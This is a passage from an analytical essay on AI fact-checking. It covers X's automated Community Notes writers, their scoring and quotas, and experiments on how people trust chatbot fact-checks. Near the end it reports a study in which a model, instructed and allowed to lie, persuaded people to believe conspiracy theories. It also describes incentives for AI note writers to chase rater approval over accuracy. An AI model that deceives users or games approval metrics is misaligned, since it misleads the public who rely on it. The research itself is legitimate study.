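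- i_n is the appeal of the note that the other terms can't explain. This is its helpfulness score.

The software does not take users' political views as an input. It estimates all these numbers together from past ratings, looking for the values that best predict them. In practice, the viewpoint number closely follows political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning raters, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

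In this invented example, ten people rate each of two notes. Let μ be 0.5, let every rater be equally generous (i_u = 0), and let f_u be −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| | Left raters who say "helpful" | Right raters who say "helpful" | Total | f_n | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

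For note A, the average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the model fits these averages when 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0. For note B, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and the same steps give i_n = 0.2.

Note A has more votes, but its viewpoint accounts for all of them. In this simplified version, one more "helpful" rating from the right would raise its score, but another hundred from the left wouldn't, because the model already predicts that the left will like it.

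X shows a note once its score passes a threshold, and rejects a note as not helpful if raters dislike it enough. All other notes keep the label "Needs More Ratings". A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most raters liked them.

This makes it hard for a partisan group to get its own notes published, but it also gives each side something close to a veto. If a politician's supporters reject an accurate correction of something he said, the correction will probably never appear.

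### Entry tests, feeds and quotas

X admitted the first automated note writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one and connect it through a public interface. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this interface in detail.

A new writer first submits practice notes that no rater sees, and software examines the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. In a third test, a model trained on past ratings predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have approved, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

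None of these tests checks whether a note is true, and they aren't very hard to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started, only five failed the test on claims and opinion. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 qualified but then published nothing. The remaining 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts were still active when the team counted.

Automated writers can write notes only on posts in feeds that X builds from users' requests for a note and from weaker signals, such as users asking Grok whether a post is true. The smaller feeds contain the posts with the most demand for a note.

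| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post on arrival | Coverage of posts that got a helpful note from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Every qualified writer gets the Small feed. The other feeds require at least 100 notes that raters have received reasonably well, and the XXL feed also requires at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days. Writers with a good record therefore get to posts about seven hours sooner, but they have to find the misleading ones among many more that are fine.

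The number of notes that a writer may publish each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

Suppose that raters find 25 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 5 not helpful, and leave 70 undecided. The hit rate is (25 − 5) / 100 = 20%, which allows 500 notes a day, the maximum. With 15 helpful, 5 not helpful and 80 undecided, it is 10%, which allows only 50. Ten more approvals in a hundred multiply the quota by ten. (X also limits how quickly a writer can expand, and cuts it to two notes a day if raters reject at least eight of its last ten decided notes.)

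Human note writers do badly by this standard. Among their notes with enough ratings to judge, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An automated writer with that record could publish about five notes a day.

The quota is a sensible defence against spam, but undecided notes also lower the hit rate, although one version of the calculation leaves out those that hardly anyone has rated. A writer can therefore improve its record by avoiding subjects that divide left and right, even where a correction would be accurate and important. This incentive seems real, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 22.2% of automated notes about celebrities and entertainment reached helpful status, compared with 15.8% of those about politics.

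### The field trial

Li and Bakker, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether a note was worth writing and, if so, wrote it. It skipped 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

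The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters submitted 108,169 ratings across both sets of notes.

The model's notes reached helpful status less often than the human ones (13.07% against 18.02%), but the gap may reflect when the notes were written. X passed posts to automated writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write as soon as they saw something wrong. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the model's. Earlier notes had more time to collect ratings and more prominent placement, so the median human note received 51 ratings and the median model note 22.

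A lack of ratings lowers a note's score even if everyone who rates it likes it. The software starts from the assumption that a note's score is zero and needs evidence to move away from it. Leaving viewpoints aside, suppose that n people rate a note d points above what the model would otherwise predict, and that λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. The best-fitting score is then:

i_n = d × n / (n + λ)

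With d = 0.4 and an invented λ of 10, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.33 and an equally popular note with 22 ratings scores 0.28. If the threshold lies between those values, X shows only the first.

When Li and Bakker counted only notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap disappeared, with 27.9% of the model's notes and 27.0% of the human ones reaching helpful status. They then reran X's scoring software using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

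This advantage is fairly small. When someone rated both a model note and a human note on the same post, they gave the two the same rating in 71.0% of cases, preferred the model's note in 15.8%, and preferred the human one in 13.2%.

Li and Bakker also compared the scores that X had assigned to the notes. The model's note beat the human note in 52.3% of pairs, but some posts had many more pairs than others. When they gave every post equal weight, the model's share of wins fell to 46.4%. The model's notes were still at a disadvantage in these scores because they arrived late, so the result doesn't show that people wrote better notes, but it makes it hard to claim that the model's were clearly better. Raters seem to have found the notes about equally good.

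Raters praised the sources in the model's notes more often than those in human-written notes (58.2% against 51.2%). When they were critical, they less often called the model's notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they were more likely to complain that its notes weren't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion.

R Street's results seem much better for automated writers. Over the seven months it studied, 18.0% of automated notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. R Street, a think tank that opposes European-style regulation of platforms, concludes that the automated notes are of higher quality. But it compared notes on different posts. People can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees, while automated writers work from posts that other users have already flagged. In the field trial,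 where people and the model wrote about the same posts, the human success rate was 18.02%, about twice R Street's figure for human notes in general. Much of R Street's gap could therefore come from the choice of posts.

### The platform team's figures for June 2026

SpaceXAI runs Community Notes and built its largest automated writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at the company, compare the Community Writer with rival software and with volunteers, so they have an obvious interest in the result. But they have published its code, and the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check much of the comparison.

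They froze the writer's design from 2 to 29 June 2026 and measured its share of the whole system:

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown to all users | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

The writer must pass the same tests and stay within the same quotas as any other. It uses ratings efficiently partly because it is selective. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on Community Notes data, then research the post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. After a note is published, software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting notes early saves raters' time and reduces the number of notes they formally reject.

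Among posts that had a helpful note, 42% had notes only from automated writers and 30% had notes only from people. The 42% can't show how many of those posts would have gone without a note if the software hadn't existed, because volunteers may have had different reasons for not writing one. Miller and colleagues take the figure as a sign that volunteers saw the automated note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because software usually posts one first. Where the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

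The team calls automated writing an addition to human work, and reports that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. But the published figures are compatible with automated notes having displaced some human ones. For every 100 helpful notes a day in September 2025, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, everyone else together produced about 89, and some of those came from other automated writers. The number written by people would then have fallen by more than a tenth. This estimate is rough because the 52% figure comes from June.

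### Do people still decide?

In one sense, people clearly decide, because no automated note appears under a post until raters with opposing views have approved it. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts from the XXL feed, and 946 of those posts ended up with one rated helpful.

But the software had made many more decisions before that. The feed contained 682,889 posts. A model discarded 83% of them as unlikely to get a helpful note, the writing models drafted notes for 76,787 of the rest, and other models rejected nearly nine in ten of those drafts. Some filter is necessary, because people could not have rated notes on all those posts. But the feed originally included 73.4% of the posts that later got a helpful note from a person, and after the first filter it included only 55.8% of them. Volunteers can still write notes on posts the software passed over, if they notice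 them.

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, although readers probably care most about whether it is accurate. Helpfulness and accuracy have gone together in the past. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. That study predates automated writers, whose developers train them on raters' past approval and select drafts by predicted approval.

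Suppose that writers propose 1,000 notes, of which 50 are false, and that raters approve 20% of the true notes and 4% of the false ones. X then shows 190 true notes and 2 false ones, so about 1% of the notes shown are false. If better sources and a calmer tone got false notes approved as often as true ones, X would show 10 false notes among 200, or 5%, the same share as among the proposed notes. People would still vote on every note, but their votes would no longer reduce the share that are false.

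There is slight evidence of this in the field trial. Among unfavourable ratings, raters marked the model's notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%, well within chance), so its small lead came from sourcing and tone. But a note can cite good sources and still be wrong, as Grok's replies about the fake Tel Aviv videos were, and a rater who doesn't open the links won't notice. The Community Writer tries to catch some of these errors by checking that a picture or video in a post matches the one in the cited source. None of Li and Bakker, Miller and colleagues, or R Street had fact-checkers verify a sample of automated notes, which would be the obvious way to find out how many false ones get through.

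A shortage of ratings also holds notes back. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, and 54% of the undecided notes in June had fewer. R Street counted 7,040 automated notes waiting for more ratings and suggests adding AI raters, whose votes would count less than a person's. This would shorten the queue but abandon the principle that only people rate notes. An AI rater trained on the same past ratings as the AI writers would also tend to share their mistakes.

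X has also tried giving people more influence over the text. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Final versions scored higher than first drafts. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised its sources, the highest rate for any type, but only 4% of those that objected to the use of AI and 1.2% of those that made value judgements.

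Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of fully automated notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main reason is probably a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five, half the number it needs, even counting everyone who rated any of its versions. Those who took part were mostly veterans with more polarised views than usual, and suggestions from the most partisan raters improved notes less. De and colleagues still see a use for the feature, because 76.5% of the posts involved had no other note.

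### Did Grok reduce the number of notes?

Li and colleagues feared that volunteers would lose interest once models could write notes, but the number of notes may have started to fall before then. In early March 2025, X launched the Grok bot that users tag under posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that they observed a substantial fall in note submissions around the time of Grok's launch. Automated note writers can't explain that fall, because X didn't allow any until six months later.

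Grok could plausibly have caused the decline in note writing. Writing a note takes research and effort, and most notes never appear, whereas asking Grok takes a few seconds and nearly always gets an answer. People who used to write notes because false posts irritated them might well ask Grok instead.

But the only evidence is that the two things happened at about the same time. Contributors might have had less to correct that spring, or have been losing interest for other reasons. The programme has no comparison group of users who couldn't ask Grok.

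Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% overall in 2025 but grew by 8% among those writing in Japanese. The growth in Japanese suggests that something besides Grok's existence affects whether people contribute. Grok may still have driven contributors away elsewhere, since Japanese users may have used it differently. The figures also count writers, and the number of notes may have changed differently.

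Later figures don't settle the question either. R Street found that people submitted between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline, and concluded that automated writers weren't displacing them. These figures are decent evidence about the first seven months of automated writing, but they begin half a year after Grok's launch, so they can't show what happened in March 2025. They also end before automated accounts reached half of the visible notes. In early 2026, Indicator said the programme was in gentle decline and that automated notes were partly hiding it. Both accounts could be right if human submissions fell in 2025 and then levelled off at a lower number.

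A better test would check whether the number of notes fell further in languages or subjects where people took up Grok quickly than in those where they took it up slowly. An even better test would follow individual contributors to see whether they wrote less after they began asking Grok. X could run this second test, but outsiders can't, because contributors are anonymous in the public data.

X has connected Grok to Community Notes. When a user asks Grok about a post, the request now also signals that the post may need a note, and that can be enough to put it in the XXL feed. Asking Grok instead of writing a note may therefore still lead to one, written by a model.

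## What people believe after reading a model's fact-check

Raters vet a Community Note before readers see it, but a chatbot's answer to "is this true?" goes straight to the person who asked, and usually only that person can catch a mistake in it. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes. The models in the earliest experiments are obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but how people responded to right and wrong answers is still worth knowing.

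### Explanations and search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's explanations with search results. It used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

Eighty online workers, in five groups of sixteen, each judged whether twenty claims were true. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages that software had retrieved. The third saw the claim with a paragraph from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, that gave a verdict and explained it. The fourth saw both the passages and the paragraph. The fifth saw a contrastive explanation, made up of one GPT-3.5 paragraph supporting the claim and another refuting it. GPT-3.5 was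 given the same ten passages, and its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. Without the passages, its accuracy was 59.5%, about the same as that of people who saw only the claim.

| What people saw | Correct where the model's verdict was right | Correct where it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
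| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

(The two approximate figures are estimates that weight the middle columns by how often the model was right.)

People took about one minute per claim when they read the model's explanation and two and a half when they read the passages, with nearly the same accuracy. At those speeds, someone reading explanations would judge 59 claims in an hour and get 44 right and about 15 wrong, while someone reading passages would judge 24 and get 17 right and about six wrong.

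When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which needed more care. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who caught a mistake most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, the model labeled as false a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

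The contrastive explanation argued both for and against each claim, so people had no single verdict to copy. They did much better on the claims that the model had got wrong, but worse on the far more numerous claims that it had got right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The paragraph supporting it stated that he did, and some people believed it, although the opposing paragraph correctly put him fifth.

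Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still more reliable, and that adding an explanation to them doesn't help further. The second conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only sixteen people per group, the study could miss a real difference of several points, and the group that saw both the passages and the explanation has the highest estimated accuracy in the table. The gap between 87% and 35% is much too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

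### ChatGPT's verdicts on forty headlines

A larger experiment measured discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly between headlines favouring one party and headlines favouring the other. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

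The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true, and sorted its answers by verdict:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants who saw its answer under every headline were no more discerning than those who saw no checks. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A group that read fact-checks written by people gained 18.1 points.

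Two kinds of answer did measurable harm. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Together, these changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment (4/20 × 12.8 + 2/20 × 9.1). The rise may come from the wording of ChatGPT's uncertain answers. They often began by saying that the story was possible, which a reader inclined to reject it could take as support. With only two headlines, though, the rise may reflect something particular to them.

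ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts didn't significantly reduce belief in those headlines. The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either. Nearly all of their benefit came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the twenty true headlines, so it could offer little of that benefit.

The comparison with human fact-checks is a limited test of people against machines because the checks differed in more than who wrote them. Every human check opened with a clear, correct verdict, whereas ChatGPT was right about 21 of the 40 headlines. The human checks also described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, which ChatGPT was not instructed to do. DeVerna and colleagues recruited the readers of the human checks in 2024, a year after everyone else, when reviewers asked for the comparison. The 18 points are good evidence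 that clear, correct checks work, but they don't show that the same text would have worked less well with a model's name on it.

In another group, participants could click to see ChatGPT's answer for each headline. They opened 21.6 answers on average, but about half opened nearly all of them and the rest only a handful. People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they had looked at its answer than when they hadn't.

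Participants chose which answers to open, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that the fact-checks backfired. They may have opened answers about stories they already half believed, or opened them to see whether the AI agreed with them. Correct "false" verdicts produced no such rise in the group that saw every answer, so the verdicts probably weren't the cause. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna suggested that some people ignore accurate information about false headlines after choosing to view it. If so, a platform can't assume that people who request a check will use it.

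### What Grok and Perplexity do on X

By 2025, many people were asking chatbots to check facts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand count 1,671,841 such requests to Grok and Perplexity in the 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, or 7.6% of everything users asked the two bots. The phrase in the title was the most common message Grok received.

Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people, so the bots' ratings aren't in themselves a sign of bias.

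The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

For 100 posts that professionals had also checked, *@Grok Is This True?* gives these rates of agreement:

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
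| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

Grok disagreed with the professionals on 45.5% of the posts, but the professionals disagreed with each other on 36%, so not all of Grok's disagreements can be counted as errors. Both bots still agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that the team reached through the developers' interface (API) agreed with fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Wack and Warren's remark that Grok matches professionals as well as they match each other therefore fits the API versions but not the bot that people use on X. Timing might explain part of the gap, because the bot replies within about a minute, often before anyone has published evidence, while a researcher can put the same question to the API months later.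 The API versions may also be better models.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the models' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

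Every Grok reply on X carries Grok's name, so the partisan result applies to real use. A reader who discounts Grok because of its name, rather than the accuracy of a particular answer, will resist its mistakes but also ignore its correct checks. This reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance.

The effect on public belief also depends on who reads the answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok in many languages from the spring of 2025 and classified 17.8% of them as attempts to verify something. This share is higher than the other study's 7.6%, probably because the two studies sampled and defined requests differently. In the sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and its replies typically reached small audiences. An experiment in which everyone reads a check beside every item therefore measures the effect of a check on its reader.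 Its result would greatly overstate Grok's effect on the average X user, who sees most posts without a check.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

If the name on a fact-check can divide readers by party, its political slant might too. He, Horne and Nevo tested this with 705 Americans in two experiments, published in July 2026 as *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both with live web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and was instructed to express right-leaning principles. Both had to cite a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes where they could.

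Each participant rated eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale of trust, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, people picked one. The researchers listed examples of the outlets each chatbot searched without calling either one liberal or conservative, and most participants correctly identified the slant. In that second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

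Trust followed the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right:

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

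When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered people's belief in it as much as a correct verdict raised it. People were somewhat less swayed when a chatbot labeled a false headline true. The left-leaning chatbot judged about 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one about 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true.

The chatbot's perceived political slant hardly mattered. In the first experiment, it had a clear effect only on true headlines that were politically unwelcome to the participant. Correctly confirming these headlines raised trust in them less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant than when they saw it as nearer the political middle. Perceived slant made no difference for false headlines.

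This result may differ from the partisan response to Grok because the two experiments varied different things. Grok has a famous owner and a public reputation, whereas nobody had heard of the two test chatbots. Readers may react more to what they know about a product than to the slant of its sources. The test chatbots also gave mostly correct verdicts, in part because both had to consult fact-checkers. The experiment therefore shows that people accept correct answers from a chatbot whose sources have an unfamiliar political slant. It is weak evidence about the more worrying case, in which a company builds a model to reach false conclusions that suit one party.

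No group rated the headlines twice without consulting a chatbot, so all the changes in the table may partly reflect participants changing their ratings because they felt the researchers expected it. This can't fully explain why trust rose after a verdict of "true" and fell after "false", but it may have made the changes larger.

### Why the results differ

DeVerna et al. found that ChatGPT's fact-checks in 2023 did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while He et al. found that checks by newer chatbots did. He et al. suggest three reasons for the difference. The older ChatGPT had no web search or special instructions for fact-checking. The headlines in the earlier experiment varied more in age. Its participants also read a fixed answer, whereas those in the newer experiment could ask as many questions as they liked.

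The verdicts themselves are probably the biggest reason. ChatGPT 3.5 already recognised 90% of false headlines, so newer models had little room to improve on those. The large change is in true headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed 15% of them, while the July 2026 chatbots confirmed 80% to 91%.

A rough calculation, using the average changes in trust from the first experiment by He and colleagues, shows how much this could matter. If a chatbot were right about 88% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, and wrong about the rest, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.70 (0.88 × 0.93 − 0.12 × 0.96) and trust in false ones would fall by 0.66, widening the gap between them by 1.36 points. If readers reacted the same way to ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts, trust in true headlines would fall by 0.46, because the model would call most of them "unverifiable", and trust in false ones would fall by 0.75. The gap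 would then grow by only 0.29.

Using the averages from the second experiment reduces the improvement from 1.57 to 0.91, because "unverifiable" verdicts did less harm there. The old model's verdicts could therefore explain much of its failure, but probably not all of it, since those verdicts should still have helped a little.

The way each team measured belief may explain some of the remaining difference. DeVerna and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer. A reader who goes from doubting a headline to being certain it's false answers "no" both times, so the fact-check appears to have had no effect. The change would show up on a five-point scale. This could also explain why even the human fact-checks barely moved belief in false headlines.

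The headlines and posts also differed, and people in March 2023 had known ChatGPT for only a few months. Nobody has shown the old answers and a current model's answers to the same readers, with the same headlines and questions, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the difference comes from better checks.

### Persuasion is not over-reliance

A reader who gives up a false belief after reading a correct fact-check has been persuaded, but hasn't over-relied on the model. A study that reports how far readers moved towards a model's verdicts, without separating right verdicts from wrong ones, can't show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

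The rate at which people accept a model's wrong answers overstates its effect, because many would have made the same mistakes without it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people went along with 65% of the wrong explanations, but those who saw only the claims got 51% of the same claims wrong. The wrong explanations therefore added about 14 points of error. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 26 points.

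We can use these figures to estimate how accurate a model must be for its explanations to be worth reading. If people always reacted as they did in 2023, explanations would beat having no help whenever the model was right more than 35% of the time, because 14 / (14 + 26) = 0.35. To beat reading the passages, the model would have to be right about 70% of the time, because explanations gained 8 points over passages where the model was right and lost 19 where it was wrong. GPT-3.5, which was right 78% of the time, was barely good enough. If a model were right 90% of the time, readers of explanations would score about 82% and readers of passages about 77%, and the explanations would take less than half as long to read.

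That is a reason to ask a good model instead of searching, but it assumes that people would catch a better model's mistakes as often as they caught GPT-3.5's, and they probably wouldn't. The readers who spotted errors in 2023 often did so because the paragraph contradicted itself, which happens less often with newer models. A model's remaining mistakes could therefore become harder to detect as it improves, the same problem described for moderators in the arithmetic of advice.

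It is also reasonable to follow a model that is usually right. Someone who accepted every GPT-3.5 explanation would have scored 78%, while people who also used their own judgement scored 74%. One participant, for example, rejected a correct answer about whether Alcatraz had a music room because of a half-remembered tour of the prison. A person can therefore over-rely on a particular answer while following a sensible policy overall. Reliance looks careless only when the reader missed some sign that the answer was wrong, as in the paragraph about Hughes.

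A model can persuade people whether or not what it says is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it, and allowed it to lie. On average, the model substantially raised belief in the theory when it argued for it and substantially lowered belief when it argued against it. Participants who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than those who talked to the debunking model did, and they reported more trust in AI. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way for a company to judge its model's fact-checks.

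More encouragingly, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect on the posts. A model instructed to mislead poses a different danger from one that gets a headline wrong by accident, but readers who see a single answer find it about as hard to tell either from a correct check.

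### Why people accept wrong answers

Researchers have proposed several causes of over-reliance. Readers may take fluent or long prose as a sign of accuracy. They may respond to a confident tone, or think of machines as objective, a habit psychologists call the machine heuristic. They may accept an answer to save the effort of checking it. An answer they read before forming an opinion may also shape what they notice afterward. All of these causes are plausible and can operate together, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the others constant, which none of the experiments above did cleanly.

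The effect of an explanation's fluency is hard to separate from the effect of its verdict. In the study by Si and colleagues, the explanations were shorter and easier to read than the passages, but they also gave a verdict, which the passages didn't. The most helpful comparison is with the contrastive explanations, which were still fluent but didn't give a single verdict. With these, accuracy on the claims the model had got wrong rose from 35% to 56%, about the same as with the passages. This suggests that having one verdict to copy did more harm than smooth writing. Fluency may still have had an effect, since two equally fluent paragraphs might cancel each other out, and 41.8% of the reasons people gave were about which paragraph was more convincing.

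The evidence on tone is inconsistent. ChatGPT's unsure answers raised belief in false headlines, while the "unverifiable" label in the July 2026 experiments lowered trust in them. Readers may feel encouraged to believe a story when told it is possible, but take "unverifiable" as a warning. But each model's uncertainty depended on the headline, so to isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see a confident or hesitant version of the same claim and verdict.

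People may have relied on the model's explanations to save effort, which would fit both the timings and their reported confidence. Participants who read explanations were less confident in their answers, right or wrong, than those who read the passages, so they seem to have accepted many explanations without being especially sure of them. But saving effort can't be the only reason. The group that had both passages and explanations took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they did read, yet they correctly judged only 43% of the claims the model got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. With groups this small, that difference may be chance. If it's real, seeing the model's answer made people worse at using the evidence they had.

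These experiments test timing less than the other causes. Si and colleagues and DeVerna and colleagues presented the claim and the model's answer together. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people gave a rating before seeing the verdict, and wrong verdicts still shifted their ratings by up to a full point on a five-point scale. Forming an opinion first may still reduce the influence of wrong verdicts, but that experiment had no comparison group that saw the verdict before giving a first rating.

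Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people do while they over-rely on a model. They planted plausible errors in the model's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants recruited at two universities as they used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers then checked how much of the false information ended up in the finished work.

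People who let few errors through read the task carefully at the start, worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and edited what they pasted. Those who let many through tended to skip the reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the model's answer. These correlations don't show that making people read the task first would prevent mistakes. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the model, and told them to use it or risk lower pay. Saving effort is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the over-reliance in this experiment, but participants may have over-relied on the model more than people who are free to take their time would.

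Some of the participants who accepted the planted errors had hesitated first. They asked the model a follow-up question and then adopted its answer, even though they could have searched the web on the same screen.

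## Tools that help people judge instead of judging for them

Asking the same model again, as some people did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, is a poor way to check an answer. Users who doubted the 2018 software by Nguyen and colleagues could instead use sliders to correct its assessment of a headline or a publisher.

### The argument and its first test

Many people distrust fact-checking services, and Nguyen and colleagues expect them to be just as sceptical of fact-checking software. Someone who doubts what they read online has little reason to accept an unexplained verdict from a machine, however accurate it is. A tool should therefore show how it reached its prediction and how uncertain that prediction is, and let users add what they know, including which publishers they trust.

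The tool lists the articles behind each prediction. Clicking on a publisher opens a page with its articles from the training data and journalists' verdicts on the claims they covered. Publishers that often supported false claims get a low reputation rating, and users can see on this page where a rating came from before changing it.

The team used simple linear models and prioritized transparency over accuracy, so that a user could follow the effect of moving a slider. A chatbot can't easily offer this, because a user can tell it to ignore a newspaper but can't see how much that newspaper had counted towards the answer.

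In the first experiment, 58 online workers saw only the headlines and publishers, and 55 also saw the software's estimates. One false claim was that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test. The software misread eight of the ten articles, probably because it had learned from unrelated stories to treat his name as a sign of support. Workers who saw these estimates made larger errors on average than those who did not, even though many of the articles denied the claim.

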